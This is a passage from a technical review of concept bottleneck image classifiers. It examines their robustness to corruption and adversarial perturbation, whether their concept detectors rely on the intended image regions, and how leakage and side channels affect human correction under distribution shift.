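In one example, DCBM correctly classified a photograph of a sulphur-crested cockatoo. Blanking out 7% of the pixels at random left the bird easy to recognise, but the activation of the top concept fell from 0.00066 to 0.00058. This was a large drop for that concept, because DCBM divides a total activation of 1 among 2,048 concepts and the concept's spread on clean images was only 0.00003. Its standardised score dropped from 4.4 to 1.6, and the prediction changed to American egret, another white bird. Motion blur reordered the photograph's concepts just as visibly, but their combined contributions still favoured cockatoo.

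These changes would be easy to miss in use. Even at severity 5, the overall size of DCBM's activation vector changed by less than 0.1%, so an alarm based on that size would not go off.

Zhang and colleagues describe the reordering of concepts as the main damage, but it may not explain why bottlenecks lose more accuracy than a probe. On ImageNet, the top concept changed for more than 80% of images, yet the bottlenecks lost about as much accuracy as the probe, which has no concepts to reorder. The embedding may also have changed more than the cosine similarity of 0.72 suggests, because that corresponds to an angle of 44° and CLIP often gives fairly similar embeddings to unrelated images.

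Since the label-free and post-hoc bottlenecks are linear in the embedding, like the probe, their extra losses on CUB must come from the particular weights they learned. Sparsity is one possible cause. Training zeroed about 99% of the weights in these two label predictors to keep them readable, which leaves fewer concepts for errors to average out over. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, and they note that their measurements at each stage are correlational.

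### Dropping the least stable concepts

Corruption moves some concept scores much more than others. Zhang and colleagues measure this with a per-concept shift score,

d_k = average of |a_k(corrupted image) − a_k(clean image)|,

where a_k is the score of concept k before standardisation and the average covers many images, all ten corruptions and all five severities. In DCBM's ImageNet concepts, d_k was around 0.05 for most concepts and up to about 0.12 for the least stable.

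They kept the concepts with the lowest d_k and retrained the label predictor on clean images. The next table shows accuracy on corrupted images at severity 3, using the number of concepts that worked best on corrupted training images.

| Model | Concepts kept | All concepts | Stable concepts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCBM, ImageNet | 1,200 of 2,048 | 45.1% | 46.4% |
| Label-free, ImageNet | 3,600 of 4,589 | 53.2% | 54.3% |
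| Post-hoc, ImageNet | 3,600 of 4,589 | 49.7% | 50.4% |
| DCBM, CUB | 256 of 1,024 | 35.1% | 44.6% |
| Label-free, CUB | 206 of 329 | 39.7% | 42.8% |
| Post-hoc, CUB | 84 of 112 | 50.8% | 52.6% |

Clean accuracy fell by no more than 0.5 points, except for the post-hoc bottleneck on CUB, which lost 1.6 points and so gained almost nothing overall. Random subsets of the same size never beat the full set on corrupted images, so the gain came from which concepts were kept, not from having fewer. The gain also carried over to new corruptions, as the pruned models still beat the full ones when tested on a corruption left out of the calculation of d_k.

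Judged by d_k, a concept whose score hardly varies between images looks stable even if it is useless. The value of d_k also depends on the scale of the scores. The post-hoc concepts on CUB had no common scale, so for that model the researchers divided d_k by the spread of each concept's clean scores.

The gains from pruning on ImageNet are small enough that other adjustments can match them. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept every concept and refitted the label predictor on a different set of clean images, tuning the penalty on its weights. Accuracy on corrupted images rose by 1.1 points for DCBM and 1.3 for the post-hoc bottleneck, but fell by 1.9 for the label-free one. The gains from pruning were larger on CUB, but all three pruned models remained at least 6 points below the linear probe.

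In DCBM, a concept's instability came partly from the image it was made from. The least stable concepts mostly came from small, thin, low-resolution segments, while the most stable came from large, sharp pictures of whole objects. Shrinking the pictures behind stable concepts to 16 pixels on the shorter side raised the median d_k from 0.044 to 0.106. Better source images might therefore make some unstable concepts usable.

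### Spatially grounded and hyperbolic bottlenecks

Two other groups report that a different bottleneck design improves robustness to corruption. In *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025) score concepts region by region. Their model, SEG-MIL-CBM, uses CLIP to choose concepts that seem to fit the image, a detection model to find them and a segmentation model to cut out the regions. It computes a class score for each region from that region's concepts, then combines these scores using learned weights.

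Eisenberg and colleagues tested their model on CIFAR-10 with 15 corruptions at five severities. Its average error was 35.8%, compared with 39.3% for a label-free bottleneck and 53.9% for a post-hoc one. It did better than the label-free bottleneck on 11 corruptions, with the largest gain on Gaussian noise (45.9% against 62.8%), but worse on snow, brightness and pixelation. It also lost less accuracy than an ordinary ResNet-50 at the higher severities, but that comparison covers only five corruptions. The tests did not include a linear probe, and the models that find the regions were themselves extensively pre-trained. Eisenberg and colleagues call these results supplementary.

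The SEG-MIL-CBM experiments on Waterbirds suggest that the regions matter more than the concepts, since separating the bird from its surroundings would help a classifier with or without concepts. Worst-group accuracy, where each group is a combination of bird type and background, was 72.0% for SEG-MIL-CBM, 57.9% for a post-hoc bottleneck and 54.6% for a label-free one. In a separate set of runs, worst-group accuracy was 71.3% with the loss that ties the scores to named concepts and essentially unchanged, at 72.0%, without it. Replacing the regions with the whole image lowered it to 68.7%.

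Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes (2026), in *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models*, changed the geometry of the embedding instead. In hyperbolic space, the available room grows exponentially with distance from the centre, which suits hierarchies that keep branching. Each concept has a cone, wide for a general concept such as "animal" and narrow for a specific one such as "dog". An image's score for a concept is

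max(0, η − φ/ω),

where φ is the angle between the image and the axis of the cone, ω is the half-width of the cone, and η sets how strict the test is. If η is 1.2, an image at 0.9 times the half-width scores 0.3, and one at 1.3 times the half-width scores zero. Most concepts score exactly zero for any given image, and a small disturbance can leave them there.

On CIFAR-100, this model was more accurate than a label-free bottleneck under 13 of 15 corruptions. Its active concepts also changed less between the clean and corrupted images. Their overlap, the number of concepts active in both images divided by the number active in either, was about 0.3 higher on average than the label-free bottleneck's and stayed above 0.7 even at the highest severity.

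However, the baseline was at a disadvantage because Uyterlinde and colleagues cut off its lower concept scores so that both models had the same number of active concepts. On clean images with a budget of five concepts, this lowered the label-free bottleneck's accuracy from 39.7% to 25.0%. When both models could use all their concepts, the hyperbolic model was also more accurate on clean images (72.2% versus 67.9%), so its lead on corrupted images may not reflect greater robustness. A linear probe on the same hyperbolic features reached 76.3% on clean images, but Uyterlinde and colleagues did not report its accuracy on corrupted ones.

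### Changes chosen to mislead the detector

Adversarial attacks, unlike blur and noise, target a particular model by searching for a barely visible change to the pixels that does it as much damage as possible. Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, were the first to attack bottleneck models in this way, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*. They looked for changes that altered the predicted concepts but not the predicted label. On bird photographs, they could erase 66% of the concepts detected by a joint bottleneck and 56% of those detected by a sequential one. On knee X-rays, they moved 62% of the concept values in the joint model and 54% in the sequential model by more than 2, enough to suggest a bone spur that was not there. As a defence, they added images altered to maximise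 concept error to the training set, which reduced the attack's success rate to 23% on birds and 1% on knees.

A correct label is therefore weak evidence that the detector is working. These attacks don't show whether the label itself is more robust in a bottleneck than in a standard model. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) compared the two on generated bird images, attacking the generator and classifier together. The bottleneck was more robust than the standard model to attacks on the generator's latent space but less robust to attacks on the concepts. Under random perturbations, it did no better than the standard model in either space.

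## Whether concept detectors recognise the intended concept

Koh and colleagues expected robustness only from bottleneck models that had learned the right concepts. Concept accuracy on ordinary test data is the usual evidence of this, and it was about 97% in their bird experiment. But their test photographs showed the same 200 species as the training photographs, with the same concept labels for each species. A network that recognised a blue jay and output the standard list of blue jay attributes would score as well as one that judged the crown, wings and breast separately. Distinguishing these networks requires images in which a concept appears without the other concepts that usually accompany it.

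### Birds with one attribute changed

Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) created 38,400 images for *SUB*, each showing one of 33 bird species from CUB with a single attribute that the species lacks, such as a cardinal with a needle-shaped bill. The 32 new attributes are 27 colours of particular body parts, four patterns and one bill shape.

Image generators tend to ignore unusual requests. Given a prompt for a blue jay with a yellow crown, the generator FLUX produced an ordinary blue jay. Bader and colleagues therefore generated two images at once. FLUX is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes a predicted part of it at each step. One prompt described the species with its new attribute, and the other described a bird for which the attribute was easier to generate. Both images started from the same noise. At each step, the method compared the two noise predictions,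 ε₁ and ε₂, element by element and used

(ε₁ + ε₂)/2 where the difference |ε₁ − ε₂| was among the smallest share η, and the original predictions elsewhere.

The share η started at 1, which kept the images identical, and fell to 0, which let them finish independently. The researchers then discarded the second image.

They selected and checked the images in four steps:

1. They generated 20 plain images of each CUB species and kept the 33 species that an existing bird classifier identified every time.
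2. They kept 45 attributes that InternVL, a vision-language model, could identify in real CUB photographs with at least 90% accuracy.
3. They generated 500 images for each of 1,485 combinations of species and attribute. InternVL rejected images that lacked the new attribute, and the researchers kept the 50 in which it was most confident. Combinations with fewer than 50 acceptable images were dropped, leaving 831.
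4. Volunteers checked 40 images per attribute. The researchers removed attributes that the volunteers confirmed in fewer than 90% of images, along with individual combinations that looked unreliable. This left 32 attributes in 768 combinations.

The next table shows how often each model predicted the new attribute and the one it replaced. It covers the 17 new attributes that are also among Koh and colleagues' 112 concepts. "Species" labels are the majority labels used in the original bird experiment, and "image" labels are the annotations of each photograph. Graded labels record the annotators' confidence instead of a yes or no.

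| Model | Training labels | New attribute reported | Old attribute reported | Concept accuracy on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | Species, yes/no | 40.8% | 48.4% | 96.7% |
| Joint bottleneck | Species, yes/no | 34.3% | 46.0% | 96.9% |
| One network per concept | Species, yes/no | 0.4% | 0.0% | 79.4% |
| Concept embedding model | Species, yes/no | 45.7% | 12.8% | 81.3% |
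| Independent bottleneck | Species, graded | 12.9% | 6.0% | 85.5% |
| Joint bottleneck | Species, graded | 5.8% | 6.0% | 86.1% |
| Independent bottleneck | Image, yes/no | 32.8% | 26.4% | 85.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | Image, yes/no | 27.1% | 32.9% | 86.0% |
| Independent bottleneck | Image, graded | 11.2% | 8.4% | 82.6% |
| Joint bottleneck | Image, graded | 6.1% | 7.6% | 75.8% |
| People | – | 94.0% | 3.2% | 82.5% |

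High concept accuracy on ordinary photographs did not indicate how well a model performed on SUB. The joint bottleneck with species labels had the highest accuracy in the last column, but like all the other joint bottlenecks, it predicted the old attribute more often than the new one.

Bader and colleagues stress that every model detected the new attribute less often than the 50% a coin flip would achieve. That comparison is a little harsh, because a coin flip would also report the old attribute half the time. The gap between the two columns is more informative, since it is zero both for a coin flip and for a detector that always answers "no". The gap was 91 percentage points for people, 33 for the concept embedding model, and between −12 and 7 for the other models.

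People also had an easier task than the bottlenecks, because they chose one option from a group, such as all the crown colours, whereas the bottlenecks judged each attribute separately. Bader and colleagues had CLIP and five similar vision-language models choose one option or "none". These models picked the new attribute for 39% to 47% of images, compared with 9% for random guessing and 92% for people. They picked the old attribute for 18% to 27%. None of them had been trained on CUB's species labels, so memorising those labels cannot fully explain the failures on SUB.

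### Whether the generated images are to blame

The detectors in these bottlenecks had learned from photographs, so they might have failed because SUB's images are artificial. Several facts count against this being the main cause. People identified the new attributes easily, and so did InternVL, because the researchers kept only the images it got right. A classifier trained on CUB identified plain FLUX images of all 33 species without error, although the researchers had chosen those species because it could. Some of the bottlenecks' mistakes were also those a detector would make if it relied on the species. Given the blue jay with a yellow crown, one bottleneck predicted exactly the concept list for an ordinary blue jay, including a blue crown.

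Some of the errors may be artefacts of using generated images. A detector that inferred attributes only from the species would have reported the old attribute for almost every image, but the independent bottleneck did so for only 48%. Either the substitution had some effect on its detector, or generated images disrupt the detector in general. Testing the same bottlenecks on plain FLUX images of the same species would distinguish these explanations. If they still detected the usual attributes, the substitution would be responsible for the errors. Bader and colleagues report species accuracy on plain images but not concept accuracy.

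Some edits also changed more than one attribute. Volunteers judged whether each bird was still recognisable as its species. They said yes more than half the time for 27 of the 33 species, but more than 90% of the time for only ten. For instance, a spotted breast made western grebes and Pacific loons look like other birds. This weakens SUB as a test of single changes, but detectors should still recognise an attribute that people could see.

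### How a detector can be accurate without using the concept

Training on species labels does not favour the crown over other evidence of the crown's colour. In CUB, a blue jay's crown is always labelled blue, so any sign of a blue jay is also a sign of a blue crown. If a detector adds up ten equally weighted signs and the crown is one of them, recolouring the crown removes only a tenth of the evidence.

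Other cues can even predict a concept's label more reliably than the concept itself. Bader and colleagues examined the 17 attributes that SUB shares with the standard list. In CUB photographs of species whose majority label marks an attribute as present, the annotation of the individual photograph agreed only 57.5% of the time. This mismatch could encourage detectors to infer features from other cues, as they seemed to do on TravelingBirds.

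A detector that infers one attribute from the rest of the bird can still withstand a change of background, because cuckoos in coffee shops have the same combination of attributes as cuckoos in forests. Such inference may even help when a wing is out of sight. SUB's results are therefore compatible with the bottlenecks' advantage on TravelingBirds. They suggest that the advantage came from using the bird instead of the background, though each detector may not have used the right part of the bird.

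If the detectors infer concepts from each other, a shift to new combinations of concepts increases both the concept error in the bound given earlier and the label predictor's own error. For example, a knee X-ray model that had learned to infer bone spurs from a narrowed joint would miss them in patients whose joints were not narrowed.

### Tests that hide or highlight parts of the image

Researchers suspected this problem soon after bottleneck models appeared. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn As Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) used saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel influences an output. In their examples, the map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird in both joint and independent bottlenecks, and the map for "leg color" missed the leg. Three ways of computing the maps gave similar results. However, the evidence is a handful of pictures, and Margeloiu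 and colleagues say saliency methods may be poorly suited to bottleneck models.

They also trained knee X-ray models with only one concept each. The joint models predicted the grade with errors of 0.44 to 0.50, while predicting it from the true value of the same concept gave errors of 0.59 to 0.80. The joint models' concept values must therefore have carried extra information about the grade, which is called leakage. The independent models' errors were close to those from the true concept values, so their detectors had not picked up this extra information, but their saliency maps were no better at highlighting the right parts of the image.

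Hiding part of an image is a more direct test. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, edited the bill out of a CUB photograph. Their detector remained highly confident that the bird's bill was black, shorter than its head and all-purpose in shape. It remained highly confident in two of these three concepts after they removed the whole head.

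In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) systematically covered the part of the image that a concept describes, then a part that belongs to an unrelated concept, and measured the average change in the concept's predicted probability. They used CUB, everyday scenes from the COCO collection (where the concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons), and simple pictures of triangles and squares.

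| Images and model | Relevant part covered | Unrelated part covered |
|---|---|---|
| Simple shapes, bottleneck | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| COCO, bottleneck | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| CUB, bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB, label-free bottleneck | 0.053 | 0.052 |

In bird images, covering the part a concept describes had almost the same effect as covering another part. Averaging over all concepts understates the changes for visible ones, because hiding the tail should not alter the prediction that it isn't red. But Raman and colleagues also separately examined tail concepts predicted with at least 75% confidence. Even large masks over the tail left those predictions mostly unchanged, apparently because the detector could predict the tail's colour from the body or head.

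In the pictures of simple shapes, by contrast, each position held a triangle or a square chosen independently of the others, so no shape could be predicted from another. Covering the relevant shape had about ten times the effect of covering another one, so the detectors depended mostly on the right part of the image when the other parts were uninformative.

They were still not immune to changes elsewhere. In a harsher test, Raman and colleagues searched for the most damaging change outside a concept's region and computed

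the average over concepts j of max |g(x′)_j − g(x)_j|,

where x′ matches the original image x inside the region of concept j but can differ anywhere else. A score of 0 means that nothing outside the region affects the prediction, and a score of 1 means that changes there can reverse it completely. All the networks had perfect concept accuracy on these pictures, but their scores were at least 0.4, and above 0.9 for networks with seven layers. The altered pictures can look like nothing in the training data, so this test measures vulnerability to attack more than reliance on other concepts. It does show that perfect accuracy on uncorrelated concepts leaves a detector free to respond to irrelevant pixels.

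### How strong the correlation has to be

To study correlation, Heidemann and colleagues generated sets of 10,000 training images and varied how often two shapes appeared together. Each image contained two to four objects of six possible shapes. They then tested the detectors on images in which all the shapes were uncorrelated. When a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a faceted ball) were the correlated pair, accuracy on the torus did not drop at any level of correlation. Accuracy on the icosphere dropped only once the correlation reached about 0.9. With less training data, it dropped at lower correlations.

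At a correlation of 1, the detectors got the torus right 99.5% of the time and the icosphere 43.1%. The network had evidently learned to detect the torus and used that detector for both concepts. The same happened with a cube and a torus, with accuracies of 44.0% and 100%. The icosphere and cube scores are below 50% perhaps because each image has room for only a few shapes, so a torus makes any other shape slightly less likely. With a cube and a sphere, which are less distinctive than a torus, accuracy was 66.1% and 78.4%, so the network probably learned a mixture of the two.

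The pattern was similar in CUB. For each pair of concepts, accuracy was measured separately on birds that had both or neither and on birds that had exactly one. The more strongly two concepts were correlated, the less accurate the detectors were on birds with exactly one. In a collection of German traffic signs, the digits 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.64. Editing the 1 out of a sign barely changed the prediction for either digit, while removing the 2 changed both predictions.

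The experiment with shapes correlated only one pair of concepts at a time, so its threshold of 0.9 may understate the risk in CUB. Only 119 of the 5,095 pairs tested in CUB had a correlation above 0.6, but a detector can combine many weak clues that together identify the species and therefore every concept.

Raman and colleagues offer a theorem about combining clues. Suppose a model already knows some concepts perfectly, and s of them are clues to another concept. Each clue appears in at least a share β of images and, when present, predicts the other concept with an error of at most α. The theorem states that some rule can then predict the concept from the clues alone with

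error ≤ α + (1 − β)^s.

With ten clues, each present in 30% of images and wrong at most 5% of the time, the bound on the error is 0.05 + 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.08. A detector could therefore be 92% accurate without using the part of the image that shows the concept.

The theorem is too strong as stated, because it holds only if the clues are roughly independent. If all ten clues always appear together, only 30% of images contain at least one, the same as with a single clue, and the other 70% contain none. Bird attributes overlap in this way, as when a bird with a blue crown also has a blue forehead. The general point still holds for varied clues, but when clues overlap, the formula can overstate the detector's accuracy.

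Correlation also has a benefit. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (2024) reports that correcting concepts by hand improved accuracy more when the concepts were more strongly correlated. Under shift, that benefit depends on the same concepts still occurring together.

### Detectors trained on other images

Many bottlenecks use detectors trained on images from a different source, so the concept may look different in the new setting. Schmalwasser and colleagues' measure of the difference between two sets of images, described earlier, had a correlation above 0.9 with the detectors' errors on artificial images.

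They repeated the test with CUB and Broden, a general collection of images labelled with concepts, after matching concepts such as "bill" and "beak". The correlation was above 0.85.

The design of the bird test may have inflated the correlation. To imitate a setting without concept labels for the birds, the researchers took images that showed a concept from one collection and images that lacked it from the other. The collection an image came from therefore perfectly predicted whether it showed the concept, and a detector could learn to recognise the collection instead. Detectors would be more likely to do this when the two collections were easier to tell apart, which would explain part of the correlation between the measure and the detectors' errors. The test also had only four pairings of training and test collections, two of which paired a collection with itself.

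### Labels from vision-language models

Having a vision-language model label the target images avoids the change of setting, but introduces labelling mistakes. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that random mistakes matter much less than consistent ones. Let δ_k(x) be the machine's label for concept k minus the true label, and a_j(x) the value of feature j in the frozen network. For a linear detector trained without a penalty on its weights, mistakes do no damage in the long run if

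the average of δ_k(x)·a_j(x) is zero for every concept k and feature j.

Random mistakes satisfy this condition closely enough, because they largely cancel out in a big training set. A model that labels every stretch of water "boat" violates it. Its mistakes always coincide with the features for water, so the detector learns to respond to water.

The researchers tested this on the 36 classes of artificial objects described earlier. The last column of the table again gives the share of correct classes when they applied the true rule to the detectors' outputs.

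| Source of concept labels | Concept accuracy | Correct classes under the true rule |
|---|---|---|
| True labels, 25% flipped at random | 98% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 4% |

Grounding DINO, which locates objects that match a phrase, had the highest concept accuracy of the three models, but applying the true rule to its detectors' outputs gave almost no correct classes. It rarely detected the concepts in these images, which lowered its concept accuracy only slightly because most concepts are absent from any one object. When the researchers instead trained the label predictor on the detectors' outputs, all four versions classified at least 99% of the objects correctly, so label accuracy can be high even when the set of concepts is nearly useless.

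*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compares machine labels with the reference annotations of three datasets: CUB, the CelebA faces, and Shapes3d, a set of computer renderings of simple objects. Precision is the share of a model's positive labels that are correct, and recall is the share of actual positives that it finds. LLaVA is a model that answers questions about images. The table gives averages over the concepts.

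| Source of labels | Shapes3d, precision / recall | CelebA, precision / recall | CUB, precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The labels were worst on Shapes3d, even though its concepts are basic colours and shapes that all three models must have met in training. Good labels on bird photographs evidently don't guarantee good labels on other kinds of image. Debole and colleagues suspect that the Shapes3d renderings differ too much from the images the models learned from. If so, covariate shift made the concept labels worse before anyone trained a bottleneck on them.

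Debole and colleagues also found that bottlenecks could predict labels well with poor concepts. On CUB, a label-free bottleneck had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.68 for label prediction, nearly the same as the 0.69 of a bottleneck trained on human annotations. Its concept score was 0.25, compared with 0.91 for the bottleneck trained on annotations. They describe the concept score as an AUROC, but that is hard to believe, because an AUROC of 0.25 would mean that the detectors ranked images worse than random guessing. The ordering of the models is probably more trustworthy than the values.

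### Remedies tested so far

Labelling each image separately removes the guarantee that the species determines every concept. On SUB, this helped a little. The independent bottleneck's detection of new attributes fell from 40.8% to 32.8%, but its predictions of the old attribute fell further, from 48.4% to 26.4%. The rate for new attributes therefore went from 8 points below the rate for old ones to 6 points above it. For the joint bottleneck, it went from 12 points below to 6 points below. Even with image labels, though, a blue jay's crown is still almost always blue in the training set.

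Training on more varied combinations of concepts addresses that problem directly. Raman and colleagues removed some combinations from their training sets and measured how much the prediction for a concept could vary between images in which that concept had the same true value. The variation shrank as they restored the combinations, on CUB, COCO and images of simple shapes. Restoring combinations also added images, so part of the improvement may have come from having more data. Photographs of birds can't supply every combination, because some, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown, don't occur in nature. SUB's images could in principle serve as training data, but Bader and colleagues used them only for testing.

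When a few training images contain only one of two correlated concepts, training can give those images more weight. Heidemann and colleagues did this by increasing the loss on them, and also trained a separate network for each concept. They call their first results promising. Bader and colleagues tested separate networks without the extra weighting, and these almost never reported any attribute on SUB. The networks had probably learned to answer "no" to nearly everything, so we can't conclude much from this result about how well separate networks work with the extra weighting.

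Changes to the training procedure helped less. Raman and colleagues tried stopping training early, penalising large weights and training on adversarial images. None of these brought the score on their harsher test below about 0.6 without reducing accuracy. They recommend concept embedding models and a probabilistic variant, which had lower scores than an ordinary seven-layer bottleneck. But on simple shapes, covering an unrelated shape changed the embedding model's predictions by 0.355, compared with 0.052 for the ordinary bottleneck. On CUB, both recommended models responded less to covering any part, relevant or not. The stronger evidence for concept embeddings comes from SUB, where they had by far the largest gap between new and old attributes, though they lost about 15 points of concept accuracy on ordinary photographs.

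There is little evidence that supervising the region of each concept helps, though it seems the most direct remedy. The vision-language-guided bottleneck in Debole and colleagues' comparison gets both boxes and labels from Grounding DINO. It can add crops of the boxed regions to its training images, so that a wing appears without the rest of the bird. On CUB, its concept score was 0.79, compared with 0.25 for the label-free bottleneck, but Grounding DINO's labels were also much more accurate there than CLIP's. Training the same network on the same labels with and without the boxes, then testing both versions on SUB, would show the effect of the boxes.

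## Side channels and human correction under shift

When a concept detector fails on unfamiliar images, a person who notices the mistake can replace the wrong concept with the right one. How much this helps depends on what other information reaches the label predictor. That information can arrive accidentally through leakage or deliberately through a side channel, and correcting the concept may not remove it.

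### How a concept score can give away the class

Suppose a bottleneck has to distinguish cats from dogs and its only concept is "fur". All the animals have fur, so a label predictor that received the true concept could only guess. But the detector outputs a score between 0 and 1, and joint training can move that score to 0.71 for cats and 0.74 for dogs. Both scores mean fur is probably present. A label predictor that computes 400 × (score − 0.725) gets −6 for cats and +6 for dogs, so it can classify every animal with about 99.8% confidence.

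Training favors this arrangement because lowering the score for cats from 0.74 to 0.71 adds only 0.04 to their concept loss, while the label loss falls from 0.69 to almost zero. But the result is fragile. If dim lighting lowers every score by 0.03, the model classifies dogs as cats. If a person confirms that a cat has fur by setting the score to 1, the label predictor computes 400 × 0.275 = 110 and predicts "dog" with near certainty.

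In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) give a similar example with two concepts. The detector rates "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and slightly below it for dogs. They point out that a correction can lower accuracy by erasing whatever the score had encoded.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as

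I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where c is the yes-or-no concepts, ĉ is the scores and H is the remaining uncertainty about the label. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, knowing that an animal has fur leaves one bit of uncertainty about its class. The score removes all of it, so the leakage is one bit.

Leakage can occur even when the concept detector and label predictor are trained separately. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits, then trained a detector for the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". The correct answer was always "no", so the true concepts could not help tell odd digits from even ones. A label predictor trained afterwards on the detector's scores still got 69% right, compared with 50% for guessing. A score depends on how far an image lies from the detector's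 decision boundary, so it also contains some information about the image's general appearance.

In another of their experiments, three independent yes-or-no concepts determined the label, which was positive when at least two were present. A joint bottleneck with labels for only two of the concepts reached an AUROC of 0.999. The true values of those two concepts allow an AUROC of at most 0.875, because the missing concept decides the label whenever exactly one of the others is present. Each of the two concept scores also predicted the missing concept, with an AUROC of about 0.75. Adding an unlabelled unit for the missing concept did not keep extra information out of the other scores, and in a separate test neither did removing the correlations between units.

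Rounding every score to yes or no, which gives a hard bottleneck, removes most leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports high accuracy from unrounded scores on datasets whose concepts carried no information about the label, but accuracy near 50% after rounding. However, Mahinpei and colleagues found that enough rounded answers, even to meaningless questions, can convey a good deal about the image.

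*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests models by training them on shuffled concept labels, which makes the concepts meaningless, so any accuracy above chance must come from leakage. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a hard bottleneck stayed at or near chance, while a label-free bottleneck was almost as accurate as with the correct labels. Replacing all the predicted concepts with their reference values raised the hard bottleneck's accuracy but sharply lowered the label-free one's. A label-free bottleneck may therefore withstand a shift without relying much on what its concepts mean, and a person who corrects those concepts may make it less accurate.

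### Why designers add side channels

A strict bottleneck loses accuracy when its concept list is incomplete. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) measured this loss on two photograph collections, CUB, which covers birds, and AwA2, which covers 50 kinds of animal. They trained each model once with the full concept list and once with a random selection. The selection kept 22 of 112 concepts for CUB (a quarter of the groups of related concepts) and 9 of 85 for AwA2. The table gives accuracy on unshifted photographs.

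| Model | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | 71.2% | 71.4% | 89.2% | 89.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 71.0% | 56.5% | 87.5% | 76.3% |
| Post-hoc bottleneck | 69.0% | 48.9% | 90.3% | 75.8% |
| ProbCBM | 68.2% | 60.6% | 85.3% | 67.1% |
| PCBM-h | 71.8% | 70.7% | 90.6% | 89.6% |
| Hybrid bottleneck | 73.7% | 72.1% | 88.2% | 89.4% |
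| Concept embedding model | 76.7% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 90.1% |
| MixCEM | 76.5% | 74.5% | 89.9% | 88.7% |

With the short lists, the joint bottleneck fell 15 points behind the end-to-end model on birds and 13 points behind on animals. The last four models, which have side channels, lost almost nothing. PCBM-h's side channel is its second predictor, and the hybrid bottleneck's is a set of unlabelled units beside the named concepts. A concept embedding model computes its concept vectors from the image, and these vectors can carry much more information than the concepts. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that such vectors tend to amplify leakage.

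Havasi and colleagues proposed a narrower side channel. Their model rounds its concepts and adds a few hidden yes-or-no concepts, z, which it learns for itself. A small extra network estimates z from the named concepts alone, so the user can switch the side channel off when a prediction has to rest entirely on named concepts. The same network helps to estimate how complete the concept list is:

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x).

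C is the information the concepts contain about the label, divided by the information the concepts and the image together contain about it. In Mahinpei and colleagues' three-concept task, two of the concepts together provide half a bit of the one bit needed to determine the label, so C is 0.5.

Researchers disagree about whether a side channel makes a model harder to correct. Havasi and colleagues report that theirs raised accuracy without harming correction, while *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) maintains that side channels sacrifice both interpretability and the ability to correct the model. The effect may depend on how much information the channel can carry, since a few binary values hold less than a long vector. It also depends on whether the images have shifted, a question Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues believe they were the first to study.

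### Leakage poisoning

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues set two requirements for concept models in real use. Completeness-agnosticism means that a model's accuracy should not depend on which concepts happened to have labels in training. Bounded intervenability means that, for every set S of corrected concepts and every test distribution,

accuracy after correcting S ≥ accuracy of the best prediction from the true values of S alone.

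The second requirement seems easy to meet, because a model could ignore the image and use only what the person told it. A small network, trained on true concepts with some blanked out at random, estimated the right-hand side.

They then added "salt and pepper" noise to the test images, setting up to 10% of the colour values to their maximum or minimum. To simulate human correction, they replaced predicted concepts with the dataset's labels, one randomly chosen group of related concepts at a time, such as all the bill colours. The table gives accuracy on birds with the full concept list.

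| Concept groups corrected | Joint bottleneck, clean | Joint bottleneck, noisy | PCBM-h, clean | PCBM-h, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 14.4% | 71.8% | 4.3% |
| 20% | 80.4% | 38.3% | 76.3% | 9.8% |
| 40% | 90.4% | 77.6% | 80.6% | 18.7% |
| 60% | 95.4% | 91.9% | 83.4% | 28.6% |
| 80% | 97.3% | 96.6% | 86.3% | 40.6% |
| All | 98.0% | 98.0% | 88.1% | 50.3% |

After every concept has been corrected, the joint bottleneck is equally accurate on clean and noisy images, because each correction sets a score to exactly 0 or 1 and the label predictor receives the same numbers in both cases. PCBM-h ends 38 points lower on noisy images because its second predictor still uses the noisy image. The post-hoc bottleneck without that predictor reached about 84% on both kinds of image.

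Concept embedding models have the same problem in a less obvious form. They compute two vectors for each concept k from the image x, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mix them according to the predicted probability p_k:

ĉ_k = p_k·c_k⁺(x) + (1 − p_k)·c_k⁻(x).

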